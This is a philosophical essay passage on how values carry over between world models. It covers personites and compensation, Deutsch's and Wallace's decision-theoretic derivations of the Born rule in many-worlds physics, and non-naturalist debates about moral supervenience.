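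Noonan responds that a community might speak of the Grote Professor at University College London as one individual who was Canadian for ten years, then became British, and did not exist while the post was vacant. People could talk this way without error, but it wouldn't follow that the professor's chair held an extra thinking being, made of the same matter as the person sitting there. "The Grote Professor" might refer to a sequence of people and dates. If Noonan is right, a new vocabulary doesn't guarantee new bearers of value, and someone who rejects both souls and temporal parts can also reject personites.

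Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, keeps temporal parts but rejects worm theory. On *stage theory*, the word "person" refers to a momentary stage, and "Mark will visit Budapest" means that a suitably related later stage visits Budapest. A long series of stages is therefore not a person, and no possible person is just like one. Kaiserman concludes that Johnston's arguments succeed against worm theory but fail against stage theory. Register's objection is that a stage's interests still depend on which later stages count as its future. R is one candidate relation, but there are stricter and looser ones, and stage theory doesn't explain why R should have a special moral role.

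### Who receives the benefit

Other philosophers reply that personites have moral status but that Mark does not wrong them. The principle of compensation requires the same person to bear the burden and receive the benefit. Kowalczyk proposes that it instead require R to connect the stage that bears the burden with the stage that receives the benefit. R connects Mark in the classroom with Mark in Budapest, so the trip compensates for the course, even for a personite that ends between the two.

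Johnston had complained that such a principle is unfair because a personite, unlike a person, must accept a benefit to someone else as compensation. Kowalczyk answers that persons can be in the same position. If Clara stops existing when she divides, a later benefit to either patient can compensate for her earlier burdens, although neither patient is Clara.

If the compensation depends on how strong R is, the principle also changes the advice we would give to ordinary people. In another of Kowalczyk's examples, a man saves money in his twenties and can take a one-month holiday at 35 or a two-month holiday at 45. Around the age of 40, amnesia and mood swings greatly weaken his psychological links with his youth, though he remains the same person. The shorter holiday might then be the better compensation for his early work. Someone who thinks he should obviously wait for the longer one has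 a reason to reject this version of the principle.

Montminy and Russo, in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites* (2024), argue that the problem rests on a mistake about what primarily has properties such as suffering and receiving compensation. On their view, stages primarily have these properties, and a stage in the classroom can have the property of *going to* receive compensation because R connects it with a later stage in Budapest. The personite also has that property because it contains the earlier stage, so it can be true that the personite will receive compensation even though it will no longer exist by then.

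Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, objects that this departs from the way worm theorists normally interpret talk about the future. Montminy and Russo justify the departure partly on the grounds that the personite shares Mark's desire for a good trip, which the trip satisfies. Noonan doubts that this covers all the cases. A seven-year-old who has to do her homework may have no wish for a good job at 21, in which case a personite that ends on her eighth birthday has no such wish either, and the dog on a diet presumably has no plans for next year.

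Soriani and Tullio (2026), in *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems*, find a further difficulty when a person divides and the two halves later fuse. Suppose one half serves a five-year prison sentence and the other stays free. After the fusion, R connects the resulting person with the prisoner both directly and indirectly, through the half that stayed free. Without a rule for combining these connections, Montminy and Russo's account risks counting the prison sentence twice. Montminy and Russo could block the indirect route by requiring strong connectedness as well as continuity. But a personite that existed only during Mark's Hungarian course might have few direct links with the later traveller, and so would again receive no compensation.

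Kowalczyk thinks that a more basic problem would remain even if there were no personites. We usually assume that a benefit makes up for an earlier burden when both fall within one person's life, but it is hard to say why that boundary should matter. Even if each of us had an immaterial soul that lasted unchanged from birth to death, and there were no shorter-lived souls, we could still ask why it matters morally that the soul in Budapest is the one that suffered through the Hungarian course.

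## Preferences in many-worlds physics, from 1999

Clara's division is hypothetical, but under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone divides all the time. An agent that accepts this interpretation can no longer rank its options using only its old value function. A proof, or attempted proof, of how a rational agent must extend its values to the new model appeared in 1999, and later versions include a supervenience principle among their axioms.

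### Every outcome in some branch

Some particles have a property called spin, and a suitable measurement of it always gives either up or down. Before the measurement, a particle can be in a *superposition* of the two, in which each outcome has a number called its *amplitude*. The squared size of the amplitude is the outcome's *weight*, and the weights add up to 1. In textbook quantum mechanics, only one outcome happens, and under the *Born rule* each outcome's probability equals its weight. Experiments confirm this rule very well.

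In the textbook theory, the quantum state normally evolves smoothly and predictably, but a measurement makes it jump at random to one outcome. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed removing the jump. Measuring a particle's spin then leaves the particle and the experimenter in a combined superposition of two states. In one, the spin is up and the experimenter has seen "up", and in the other, the spin is down and the experimenter has seen "down". Contact with the surroundings keeps the two states from noticeably affecting each other, a process called *decoherence*. Each state is called a *branch* and looks like an ordinary world to the people inside it. Since both outcomes occur, it is no longer clear what the Born rule's probabilities are probabilities of.

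Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to winning a bet and 0 to losing it. In the old model, only one of these outcomes occurs, but in the new model both occur, in separate branches. Unlike de Blanc's agent, whose atoms may vanish from its quantum model, this agent can still find the things it values, but it has not assigned a value to both outcomes occurring together.

### Deutsch's two-branch game

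In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (Deutsch 1999), a player receives a payoff that depends on a measurement. The player knows quantum mechanics except the Born rule, and is rational in a sense defined without probability. A game's *value* is the guaranteed payoff that the player would find as good as playing. Deutsch assumed that two payoffs together are worth their sum, and that the two sides of a bet have opposite values.

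Let a game pay 10 on "up" and 0 on "down", with equal amplitudes, and call its value $v$.

1. The banker in this game receives −10 on "up" and 0 on "down". That side of the bet is worth $-v$.
2. Give the banker an extra 10 whatever happens. The banker now receives 0 on "up" and 10 on "down", which is worth $10 - v$.
3. The amplitudes are equal, so this is the original game with "up" and "down" exchanged, and it is also worth $v$.
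4. Therefore $v = 10 - v$, and $v = 5$.

Deutsch extended this to any number of outcomes with equal amplitudes, for which the value is the plain average of the payoffs. Outcomes with unequal amplitudes can be split into equal pieces. If outcome $i$ has weight $w_i$ and payoff $x_i$, the general result is

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

which is how someone who believed the Born rule would value the game.

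Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Step 3 does rely on an unstated assumption, because paying out on "down" requires a different physical process than paying out on "up", and the player might care which one occurs. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds two further assumptions in the proof. One amounts to the rule that probabilities of separate outcomes add up. The other is that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time.

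### Wallace's axioms

The philosopher David Wallace spent several years rebuilding the proof to make its assumptions explicit. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) proves that the player is indifferent to the choice of process, instead of assuming it. Wallace represents an act, including any measurement and payment, as a transformation $U$ that takes the state $\psi$ of the agent's branch to a new state $U\psi$. A *reward* covers everything the agent cares about within a branch.

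The axiom called *state supervenience* concerns two acts, $U$ and $V$, that are available in state $\psi$, and two others, $U'$ and $V'$, that are available in state $\psi'$:

$$\text{if } U\psi = U'\psi' \text{ and } V\psi = V'\psi', \text{ then } U \succ^{\psi} V \text{ exactly when } U' \succ^{\psi'} V'.$$

Here $U \succ^{\psi} V$ means that the agent prefers $U$ to $V$ when in $\psi$. The agent's preferences between acts must therefore depend only on the physical states those acts produce. Like Klagge's ascriptive supervenience, this is a requirement on attitudes.

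There are nine other axioms. The first four say which acts are available, and the rest constrain preferences.

| Axiom | Content | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can bring about any reward in any branch | Supplies bets to compare |
| Branching availability | The agent can split a branch into parts of any chosen weights | Turns unequal branches into equal ones |
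| Erasure | The agent can destroy the record of a result and keep the reward | Makes different bets end in the same physical state |
| Problem continuity | Acts very close to an available act are also available | Supplies the small changes that solution continuity needs |
| Ordering | Preferences rank all available acts and are transitive | Links one comparison to the next |
| Diachronic consistency | If the agent's future selves will all prefer one continuation, the agent prefers it now | Carries later preferences back to the first choice |
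| Macrostate indifference | Microscopic detail within a branch doesn't matter to the agent | Helps give rewards a fixed order |
| Branching indifference | Splitting doesn't matter if every resulting self keeps the same reward | Lets the agent split and erase at no cost |
| Solution continuity | Tiny changes to two acts don't reverse a preference between them | Excludes infinite and infinitesimal values |

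### A bet worth 9

Under the theorem, a bet that pays 10 in a branch of weight 0.9 and 0 in a branch of weight 0.1 has the value 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

First, suppose the winner makes a further measurement that splits the winning branch into nine, each with weight 0.1 and a payoff of 10. By branching indifference, the winner doesn't mind the split, so by diachronic consistency, the original agent values the bet the same with or without it. There are now ten branches of equal weight, and nine of them pay 10.

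Once every record of which branch is which has been erased, any other bet that pays 10 in nine out of ten equal branches can end in exactly the same physical state. State supervenience therefore makes all such bets equally good, whichever branch loses. By Deutsch's result for equal amplitudes, the value of each bet is 90/10 = 9. Wallace instead defines a reward as worth 9 on this scale when the agent finds it exactly as good as the bet. By the theorem, a single scale of this kind ranks every act.

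Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together rule out counting branches equally, which is many people's first thought because each branch contains a copy of the agent and no copy can feel its own weight. Under equal counting, the bet is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Suppose the winner then makes one more measurement, with two outcomes and no effect on the payoff. Now two branches out of three pay 10, and counting gives 6.67. But the winner is indifferent to the extra measurement, by branching indifference, so diachronic consistency requires the two bets to have the same value. If the loser's branch split into nine instead, counting would lower the value to 1.

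State supervenience allows branches to be counted. The number of branches is a feature of the final state, so someone who counts them will always rank acts equally when their results are the same. State supervenience does exclude a rule that takes its weights from some quantum state other than the real one, because two acts with the same real result could then receive different values. Supervenience is therefore only part of the argument, and much of the rest depends on branching indifference. This is a judgement that one distinction in the new model doesn't matter, like the judgements the hospital had to make about its anaesthetised patients. Wallace's reason for it is physical. Decoherence doesn't fix the number of branches, which depends on how finely one chooses to divide them, and nobody can stop the splitting. The total weight of the winning branches, however, stays the same under any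 finer division.

The theorem is about rational preference, not moral fact, and the values 10 and 0 come from the agent. By the same proof, someone who values a rival's ruin at 10 must assign a value of 9 to a bet that ruins the rival in a branch of weight 0.9. To find the correct value of a branching world, a moral realist would need a further premise, for example that suffering confined to a branch of weight 0.1 is a tenth as bad as the same suffering in every branch. The proof also assumes that someone has already sorted quantum states into rewards, so an agent who doesn't know which patterns of particles amount to pain won't learn it from the axioms.

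### Caring about all the branches

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that many-worlds physics gives people something new to care about. If all the outcomes are real, an agent may have preferences about the whole set, whereas nobody had to decide how to treat the other outcomes when only one was real. Price denies that rationality dictates what these new preferences should be.

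In Price's example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg, and a clinic offers to replace it with a copy of the other one. The swimmer then learns that the clinic copies the whole patient and takes the leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. Price would be much less happy with this, and no happier on hearing that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight. In a single world we can ignore an unlikely disaster because we are confident that it won't happen, but in Everett's world it certainly happens to someone.

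Wallace replies that an agent with these concerns can give terrible outcomes a much lower value and still follow the Born rule. An agent who refuses to accept any suffering, however small the branch, violates continuity. Wallace allows that one could drop continuity and extend the Born rule to infinitely bad outcomes.

This answers the worry about suffering better than the worry about fairness. Price asks whether it is better to leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal shares. If seven branches of equal weight replace the children, diachronic consistency requires the unequal shares, because six future selves prefer them and the seventh loses nothing. Lowering the value of bad outcomes does not change this result. An agent could count "having less than my counterparts" as a separate, worse reward, and Wallace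 permits similar moves elsewhere. But he admits that decision theory would be impossible if every reward depended on how it came about.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, accepts that an agent facing a measurement has nothing to be uncertain about, and interprets the weight of each future branch as how much a rational agent cares about it. Price asks why anyone should care less about a person because that person's branch has a low weight.

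The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly alternative, which he explains in *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007). His agent multiplies each branch's weight by the agent's body mass in that branch, despite having no preference between certainly being fat and certainly being thin. Suppose a bet pays 10 in one branch and 0 in another of equal weight. The bet is worth 5 if both future selves weigh 80 kg, but 10 × 120/200 = 6 if the winner weighs 120 kg and the loser 80 kg. Wallace answers that this violates diachronic consistency, because before branching the agent has a reason to make the winner overeat, but the winner has no such reason.

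Albert also complained that a theory of betting doesn't explain why experimenters see the frequencies they do. For example, a proof that we should bet at nine to one on "up" doesn't explain why nine results in ten come out "up". Wallace deliberately left the question of evidence to other work.

### Whether the axioms are requirements of reason

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, thinks Wallace uses the vagueness of branches selectively. Wallace treats it as an objection to counting branches, but it also makes their weights slightly vague. There may then be no fact about which of two very similar acts has the higher weighted value, yet the ordering axiom requires a definite ranking of every pair of acts.

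The two kinds of vagueness differ greatly in size. If the weight of the winning branch is uncertain by one part in a million, the value of the bet is still within about 0.00001 of 9, while counting branches can give almost anything between 0 and 10. Kent's point does show that the exact theorem describes an idealised agent, and that ideal may be hard to approach. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ and value −10³⁰ lowers a bet's value by 100,000, so someone who strictly follows the Born rule can't ignore even a branch that small.

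Kent also doubts diachronic consistency. Someone might want some of their future selves to be kings and others beggars, knowing that any beggar will try to become a king. Wallace thinks such conflicts are possible occasionally, but that nobody could act at all if they were widespread, because people branch so often. Kent answers that our values change all the time and we manage to act anyway.

State supervenience has its own critics. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) accepts most of the formal proof, but objects that Wallace doesn't explain why the agent's initial state should be irrelevant. In *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, Jansson shows how the initial state could matter. An agent, Everley, has measured 1,000 particles with equal amplitudes for + and −, and has seen + 900 times. Everett's theory guarantees that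 a branch like this exists. Everley decides to give + a weight of 0.9 in future bets. If she had seen − 900 times, she would have favoured − instead. Once she erases her records, the bets available in the two situations can lead to the same final states, yet she ranks them differently.

Everley violates state supervenience because her preferences don't supervene on the results of her acts alone, but they still supervene on the physical facts, which include her records. As with personites, the dispute is about which facts belong in the supervenience base. Everley knows that the amplitudes are equal, but Jansson argues that calling her irrational for not putting the 900 results down to luck already treats weights as probabilities, which is what Wallace set out to prove. Jansson's objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes state supervenience look less like a plain consequence of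 believing in physics.

Others have looked for the Born rule outside decision theory. Saunders, in *Physical Probability and Locality in No-Collapse Quantum Theory*, uses postulates about physical probability, including a locality condition, to argue that branches of equal amplitude are equally probable. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, adds the rule to Everett's theory instead of deriving it. He treats it as a law about what an observer's future selves will find recorded, just as one-world theories add it as a law. On his view, a proof that rational agents must use the weights would not by itself make them objective probabilities. Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes argued in 2026 that adding the rule as a law cannot work either. If it does work, an agent who maximises expected value will again value the bet at 9, and state supervenience is not needed.

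## Parfit, Enoch and other non-naturalists, 2003–2019

Wallace's theorem starts from values that an agent already has. Non-naturalists want to know which values are correct, and they think that no natural description of a situation, quantum or otherwise, includes the answer. Yet most of them agree that moral facts can't differ unless natural facts do. From 2003 onwards, several tried to explain why. Their explanations matter in practice to someone with a new world model, because whatever connects natural facts to moral ones might also help that person infer moral facts from the model's descriptions.

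### Moral facts made of natural ones

In his 2003 book, which included an answer to Blackburn, Russ Shafer-Landau proposed that natural facts *exhaustively constitute* moral ones. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, describes Shafer-Landau's example of a woman, Jane, whose generosity consists in facts such as her readiness to help people in need without regard to her own interests. Other people's generosity can consist in different facts, so generosity is not identical to any one natural property. But natural facts completely make up each person's generosity, so two people can't differ in generosity without a natural difference.

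Constitution would help an agent with a finer world model, because it seems to be transitive. If Jane's generosity consists in her readiness to help, and neuroscientists find that this readiness consists in certain brain processes, then her generosity consists in those processes, and the agent can keep its verdict on her. A stranger with different brain processes is harder to judge. If he is generous, his generosity consists in some natural facts about him, but the agent can't tell which ones until it discovers that he is ready to help people.

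Väyrynen has two objections to the proposal. If natural facts wholly make up every moral fact, moral facts no longer seem to be of their own kind. A statue may differ from its clay in what it could survive, but it is still clay in the shape of a statue. Väyrynen also doubts that constitution can vary from case to case as the view requires. One statue can be bronze and another marble because they are two objects, but generosity is a single property, and it is hard to understand how it could consist of one set of properties in Jane and another in her neighbour. Michael Ridge has discussed a possible reply, which treats Jane's generosity and her neighbour's as two separate things that merely resemble each other, so that each could have its own constituents.

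Shafer-Landau also compared moral properties to mental ones, which different physical states can realise. Väyrynen thinks the comparison is weak. If brain states realise someone's belief, no silicon chip realises the same belief at the same time, whereas one person can be virtuous through wisdom, courage and generosity at once.

### A necessity that nothing explains

Shafer-Landau wrote, too, that the right set of natural properties "metaphysically must give rise to" a moral property. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, replies that this only states the connection that needs explaining. He developed the complaint into an argument against non-naturalism in general:

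1. If two possible worlds are identical in all base respects, they are identical in all ethical respects.
2. Non-naturalists must take this to involve a *brute* necessary connection, meaning one that nothing explains, between discontinuous properties.
3. Commitment to brute necessary connections between discontinuous properties counts significantly against a view.

Two properties are *discontinuous* when they are not identical, neither reduces to the other, and their natures are not closely related in the way that those of crimson and red are. The third premise is a weaker version of Hume's dictum, which rules out all necessary connections between distinct things. McPherson allows that a view might be worth accepting despite a brute necessity, so he concludes only that the brute necessity counts seriously against non-naturalism.

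He supports the first premise by generalising from particular cases, and he deliberately does not try to say which base properties are relevant. The premise would still be true if the moral status of the Rwandan genocide depended on the location of an atom on Mars. To exclude that possibility, he would have to say which natural facts matter, which is a task for moral theory. An agent could therefore accept the whole argument without learning anything about which details of its new world model to examine.

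Non-naturalists most often attack the second premise. McPherson uses a drinks machine much like Block's to illustrate the kind of explanation they would need. An arrangement of plastic, steel and cans must be a drinks machine if its physical make-up guarantees that it gives out a drink when someone puts in a dollar. This connection is necessary but not mysterious. Nadeem Hussain had pointed out that such explanations work smoothly because the function is causal. Non-naturalists do not think that goodness is a causal function. Many think it is too different from anything natural, and Parfit compared the difference to that between rivers and sonnets. Nobody feels that a drinks machine is too different from plastic and steel to be physical, so the comparison with mental properties offers non-naturalists little help.

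Non-naturalists could try to make the connection part of what a moral property is. Suppose that to be a reason is to play a certain justifying role and to have the base property *B* as its realiser. Every reason would then have *B* by definition. McPherson compares this with defining a bachelor as an adult unmarried man. Each part of that definition can occur without the others, since there are married men and unmarried women. But the justifying role can occur only with *B*, and the definition doesn't explain why. McPherson calls this "bruteness revenge", because the attempt to explain one brute connection produces another.

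### Enoch's norms and concepts

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch divided the problem of supervenience in two, as Rocheleau-Houle explains in *Non-Naturalism and the Metaphysics of Normative Properties* (2018). *Specific* supervenience concerns which natural properties moral properties go with. If wrongness goes with failing to maximise happiness, for example, the problem is to explain why it goes with that and not with something else. *General* supervenience is the claim that moral properties go with some natural properties or other.

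Enoch explains specific supervenience by the content of the basic moral norms. If it is a basic norm that failing to maximise happiness is wrong, that norm explains why every act that fails to maximise happiness is wrong. This part of his view would be the most useful to an agent with a new world model, because the norms determine the content of the mapping. They do so in terms of what they are about, in this case happiness. The agent must already know the norms and be able to recognise happiness in the new model.

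Enoch holds that general supervenience is a conceptual truth, much as Hare did. He takes it to be a basic feature of moral words that has no further explanation. It requires an agent to treat like states alike but does not specify how to treat them.

Many non-naturalists have given this conceptual answer to the supervenience problem. Väyrynen argues that it explains the wrong necessity, an objection he credits to James Dreier. The formula for strong supervenience contains two necessity operators, an outer □₁ and an inner □₂. Reflection on the concept of wrongness may show that, as □₁ requires, every wrong act must have some base property *G* that guarantees its wrongness. But □₂ is the guarantee itself, which connects a particular natural property with wrongness, and hardly anyone thinks that this connection is conceptual. McPherson's challenge is to explain how *G* can guarantee wrongness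 if the two are so different, and the conceptual answer doesn't address that.

Väyrynen borrows Nicholas Sturgeon's comparison with magnets. Even if the concept of a magnet included attracting iron, we would still need physics to explain how magnets do it. Dreier's own example is St Francis. If someone asked how the property underlying Francis's goodness guarantees that he is good, it would not answer the question to say that goodness is a moral property and that some underlying property must therefore guarantee it.

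McPherson adds that realists can't create necessary connections by definition. If he could introduce the word "kats", make it refer to cats, and also make it true by definition that all kats wear hats, then every cat would have to wear a hat. Enoch could reply that our concepts only restrict which properties count as wrongness, so a property that varied between exact duplicates would not count. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why any property meets this restriction. Enoch would still have to explain how a property can be wholly unlike natural properties and yet unable to vary unless they do.

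In 2014 Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offered a conceptual answer that does address □₂. They argued that some specific moral claims, which they called *moral fixed points*, are conceptual truths. One is that it is wrong, at least absent some weightier consideration, to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. On their view, applying to recreational slaughter is part of the essence of the concept of wrongness. Rocheleau-Houle objects that this restates the connection between the two properties as one between two concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that a brute connection between concepts is suspicious in the same way.

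If fixed points exist, a change of physics would not overturn them. They would also be far more informative than general supervenience, since they would rule out some mappings. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau limit them to "beings like us in a world such as ours", meaning creatures that have bodies and memories, feel pleasure and pain, and die, in a world with laws and regularities close to those on Earth. Someone whose new world model described creatures that never died could not assume that the fixed points applied to those creatures.

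### Scanlon's pure principles

T. M. Scanlon, writing in 2014, tried to explain supervenience without any special connection between two kinds of property. His example is a piece of metal with a sharp edge. The sharpness of the edge is a reason for me not to press my hand against it. Scanlon calls this a *mixed* truth, because it depends partly on the natural fact that the edge is sharp. The other part is a *pure* truth, which Scanlon writes as

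$$R(p, x, c, a).$$

Roughly, this means that if *p* were true and person *x* were in circumstances *c*, then *p* would be a reason for *x* to do *a*. Here *p* is the claim that the edge is sharp, and *a* is keeping my hand away from it. The pure truth holds even if the edge is blunt.

Scanlon holds that pure truths are necessary, and supervenience follows from that. Let *P* be the set of all pure truths, *n*(*w*) the natural facts in a possible world *w*, and *X*(*w*) the mixed truths there. The pure truths and the natural facts together determine the mixed truths, so there is a function *f* such that

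$$X(w) = f(P, n(w)).$$

*P* is the same in every possible world, so if two worlds have the same natural facts, *n*(*w*) = *n*(*w*′), then *X*(*w*) = *X*(*w*′). For this to work, Scanlon has to specify the circumstances *c* in enough detail. If I were wearing thick gloves, the sharp edge might give me no reason to keep my hand away, but then *c* would be different and the original pure truth would be unaffected.

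Mark Schroeder replied that Scanlon has only moved the brute necessity, since saying that *R* necessarily holds of a proposition, a person, some circumstances and an action already means that distinct things stand in a necessary relation. Väyrynen asks a simpler question, which is why *R* holds of this combination rather than a different one. Scanlon appears to think that pure truths have no explanation. The derivation above is valid, but it assumes the necessity of *P*, which was the puzzling part.

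Scanlon's division does show clearly what can survive a change of world model. The villagers who stopped believing in spirits lost a natural belief, that spirits live in the grove. They can still think that if spirits did live there, this would be a reason not to disturb them. Biology can't refute that pure truth, because it never depended on spirits existing, but it no longer applies to anything in the village.

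New descriptions cause more difficulty. Let *q* be a complete account of the positions of the atoms in the sharp piece of metal. Nobody has considered this proposition before, so whether it is also a reason for me to keep my hand away is a new question. It is easy to answer because materials scientists can tell from *q* that the edge is sharp and will cut skin, and an agent can then apply the pure truth it already knows. Nobody yet knows how to tell from an account of the atoms that someone is in pain.

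### Parfit's truths without a place in reality

Derek Parfit defended non-naturalism at length in *On What Matters* (volumes 1 and 2, 2011; volume 3, 2017). He held that some truths about reasons are necessary and irreducible, like those of mathematics. *Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism* (2010) quotes him as adding that these truths "have no ontological implications". On this view, they can hold without reasons existing either in the natural world or in a realm outside space and time. Parfit later named this position Non-Realist Cognitivism. In *Responses* (2017), he observes that mathematicians need not fear that all of arithmetic is false because there aren't any numbers.

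If Parfit is right, McPherson's second premise has little to apply to, because McPherson aimed the challenge at people who think that moral properties exist in a substantial sense and set aside those who deny it. But many philosophers find Parfit's alternative hard to understand. Akhlaghi, in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating*, describes it as the view that claims about reasons can be true even though no part of reality makes them true. This raises the question of how true claims about reasons differ from false ones. Parfit could reply that the same question arises for arithmetic, where most people are confident that true and false claims differ, whatever they think numbers are. But mathematicians can settle most disagreements about particular sums by proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable method, so the claim that moral truths are as independent of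 the world as mathematical ones is less reassuring.

Parfit's distinction also gave him an answer to Jackson, who had argued that rightness must be a natural property because some natural description necessarily fits all and only the right acts. Parfit replied that "property" has more than one sense. In one sense, two concepts that necessarily apply to exactly the same things refer to the same property. In another, finer sense, saying that a proof has the property of being valid just means that it is valid. Being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4 are one property in the first sense but two in the second, because being the one is not *what it is* to be the other. Jackson could therefore be right that rightness is a natural property in the first sense, and Parfit right that it is not one in the second.

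The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III* argues that this turns a real disagreement about properties into a misunderstanding about words. "The star is a black hole" and "the star has the property of being a black hole" are equivalent, but that doesn't make a black hole any less substantial, so the same equivalence can't show that wrongness is insubstantial. The review also suggests that Parfit's finer properties may just be ways of thinking about ordinary ones. The naturalist Peter Railton was willing to accept them on those terms. If this reading is right, Parfit and his opponents disagree much less than he had once believed.

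Parfit's discussion of heat is more directly relevant to changes of world model. Naturalists often say that rightness could turn out to be a natural property, as heat turned out to be molecular energy. Parfit replied that our concept of heat is of whatever property melts solids and causes certain sensations in us, which leaves a gap for scientists to fill by finding that property. He thought the concept of a reason has no such gap. Physics might help us find the property that *makes* something a reason, but that property would not be the same as *being* a reason, just as the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine but is not the same as the Moon's shining.

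Jackson and Philip Pettit had proposed filling in moral concepts much as the concept of heat is filled in, by specifying the role of rightness entirely in non-moral terms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit's discussion of Jackson does not address this possibility. If Jackson and Pettit are right, an agent could look for rightness in a new model by looking for whatever plays that role. If Parfit is right, the agent must already know the principles about reasons, and the new physics can help only with the natural facts those principles mention.

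### What a brute necessity costs

None of these non-naturalists has explained why the most basic moral truths are as they are. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, reports that Enoch concedes that some basic relations between moral and natural properties have no explanation and that this violates Hume's dictum. Enoch compares theories by counting "plausibility points", and he thinks the loss is acceptable if non-naturalism has to give up only a "piece of metaphysical dogma".

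Shafer-Landau argued that everyone has to stop explaining somewhere. We don't usually ask physicists what makes the most fundamental laws of nature true. McPherson answers that the dispute is about unexplained necessities, and most philosophers don't think laws of nature are metaphysically necessary. Mathematics is a better comparison, if numbers exist and stand in necessary relations that nothing explains. But mathematics has been extraordinarily successful, and McPherson thinks the comparison would show only that enough success can justify accepting such relations. Some non-naturalists would rather give up the first premise. *Moral Supervenience*, for example, defends the possibility of a world naturally identical to ours in which different moral principles are true.

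It is difficult to say how heavily bruteness counts against non-naturalism, and McPherson admits that arguing about its exact weight would be "a tortured endeavor". Bruteness poses a more practical problem for an agent trying to map its values from one world model to another. We can work out that something is a drinks machine from its parts because we know how the parts produce the function. If basic moral truths are brute, they cannot be worked out from the natural facts in this way, so an agent that had lost its moral beliefs could not recover them even if it knew all the physics. It would need whatever other access people have to basic moral truths, and supervenience does not explain that access.

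### A principle about pain in a new vocabulary

Suppose the agent has not lost its moral beliefs, and knows for certain that if an act would cause pain, that is a reason not to do it. Enoch could treat this as a basic norm and Scanlon as a pure truth. Parfit accepted something close to it, since he thought that the nature of agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it. The agent now adopts a physiological model that doesn't use the word "pain". The model records whether damaged tissue is sending signals along the nerves, and whether a creature will give up other things it wants in order to escape its present state. Here are three candidate translations:

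| Case | Pain is damage signals | Pain is a state the creature will pay to escape | Pain requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a burnt hand | Pain | Pain | Pain |
| An amputee who feels pain in a missing hand | No pain | Pain | No pain |
| A frog without a brain that pulls its leg away from acid | Pain | No pain | No pain |

All three translations are compatible with the principle, which is about pain, however anyone describes it. We have good grounds to reject the first and the third, because the amputee is plainly in pain even though no tissue in the missing hand is sending signals. The second is too broad, because people will also pay to escape boredom or a bad smell. We can tell this because we know what pain is like and can ask the amputee. An agent with only the principle and the physiological records could not have chosen between the columns.

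A non-naturalist can fairly say that this is a gap in the agent's knowledge of natural facts. Once the agent finds out whether the frog is in pain, it can apply the principle. But sometimes a new model divides an old concept, and then the gap is partly moral. For example, a drug might remove all of a patient's dislike of a sensation but leave the sensation exactly the same. Under the old principle, pain was a reason, and people had never needed to ask whether the sensation or the dislike mattered. Parfit's formulation settles the case, since he describes agony as sensations that we intensely dislike, and this patient does not dislike the sensation. But someone who had learned the principle with the plain word "pain" would still have to decide which of the two it was about, even with a complete account of the patient's nervous system.

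Promises raise a milder form of the same difficulty. An agent might accept the principle that if you promised to do something, you have a reason to do it, but have a world model that consists only of sound waves and brain activity. An actor who says "I promise to marry you" on stage can produce the same sounds as a man who proposes in earnest. To apply the principle, the agent has to work out from the record that one of the speakers was performing in a play and that his audience knew it. A man who says "yes, of course" without listening when his wife asks him to collect the children is a harder case. Even if the record showed exactly how little attention he was paying, the agent would still have to decide whether that was enough for a promise.

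## Which properties, and in which possible worlds: disputes of 2009–2026

An agent that looks for promises in a record of sound waves and brain activity needs to know whether the record leaves out anything that matters morally. Supervenience would help if philosophers agreed on which properties form the base, but they don't. In 2009 Nicholas Sturgeon argued that philosophers who all accept moral supervenience have different bases in mind, and that no single base is acceptable to everybody. Others have questioned whether moral supervenience holds in all possible worlds. They think an exact natural duplicate of our world could have had different moral truths.

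### Candidates for the base

Sturgeon accepted the most common version, on which morality supervenes on natural properties, but only because he was already a naturalist. As McPherson explains, someone who believes in God will probably think that God's wishes matter morally, and most definitions of "natural" exclude them. In *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, Ridge (2007) responds to a draft of Sturgeon's paper and uses the example of an afterlife. Suppose two possible worlds have exactly the same natural history, but oath-breakers suffer after death in only one of them. People in that world have a reason to keep their oaths that people in the other world lack. This is a difficulty even for those who don't believe in an afterlife, because supervenience is a claim about every possible world.

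We could include the supernatural by saying that morality supervenes on all non-moral properties, but this claim can't be true just because of what moral words mean. Suppose that goodness just is pleasantness, and that pleasantness is a basic feature of experience that nothing physical fixes. Two worlds could then be alike except that experiences in one of them are more pleasant. Since pleasantness is a moral property on this theory, the worlds differ only morally. The theory may well be false, but people who hold it do not misunderstand the word "good".

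Jackson's descriptive base can handle this example, since "pleasant" is a descriptive word, but our language may lack words for some differences that matter. We could extend the base to whatever *some* possible language could describe, but then we would have to sort the words of unknown languages into descriptive and evaluative ones, and it isn't clear that anyone can do this even for English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that evaluation is something a speaker does with a whole sentence, not part of the meanings of its words. For example, one tenant might say "It's a small flat" as a complaint, while another who hates cleaning might say it as a recommendation.

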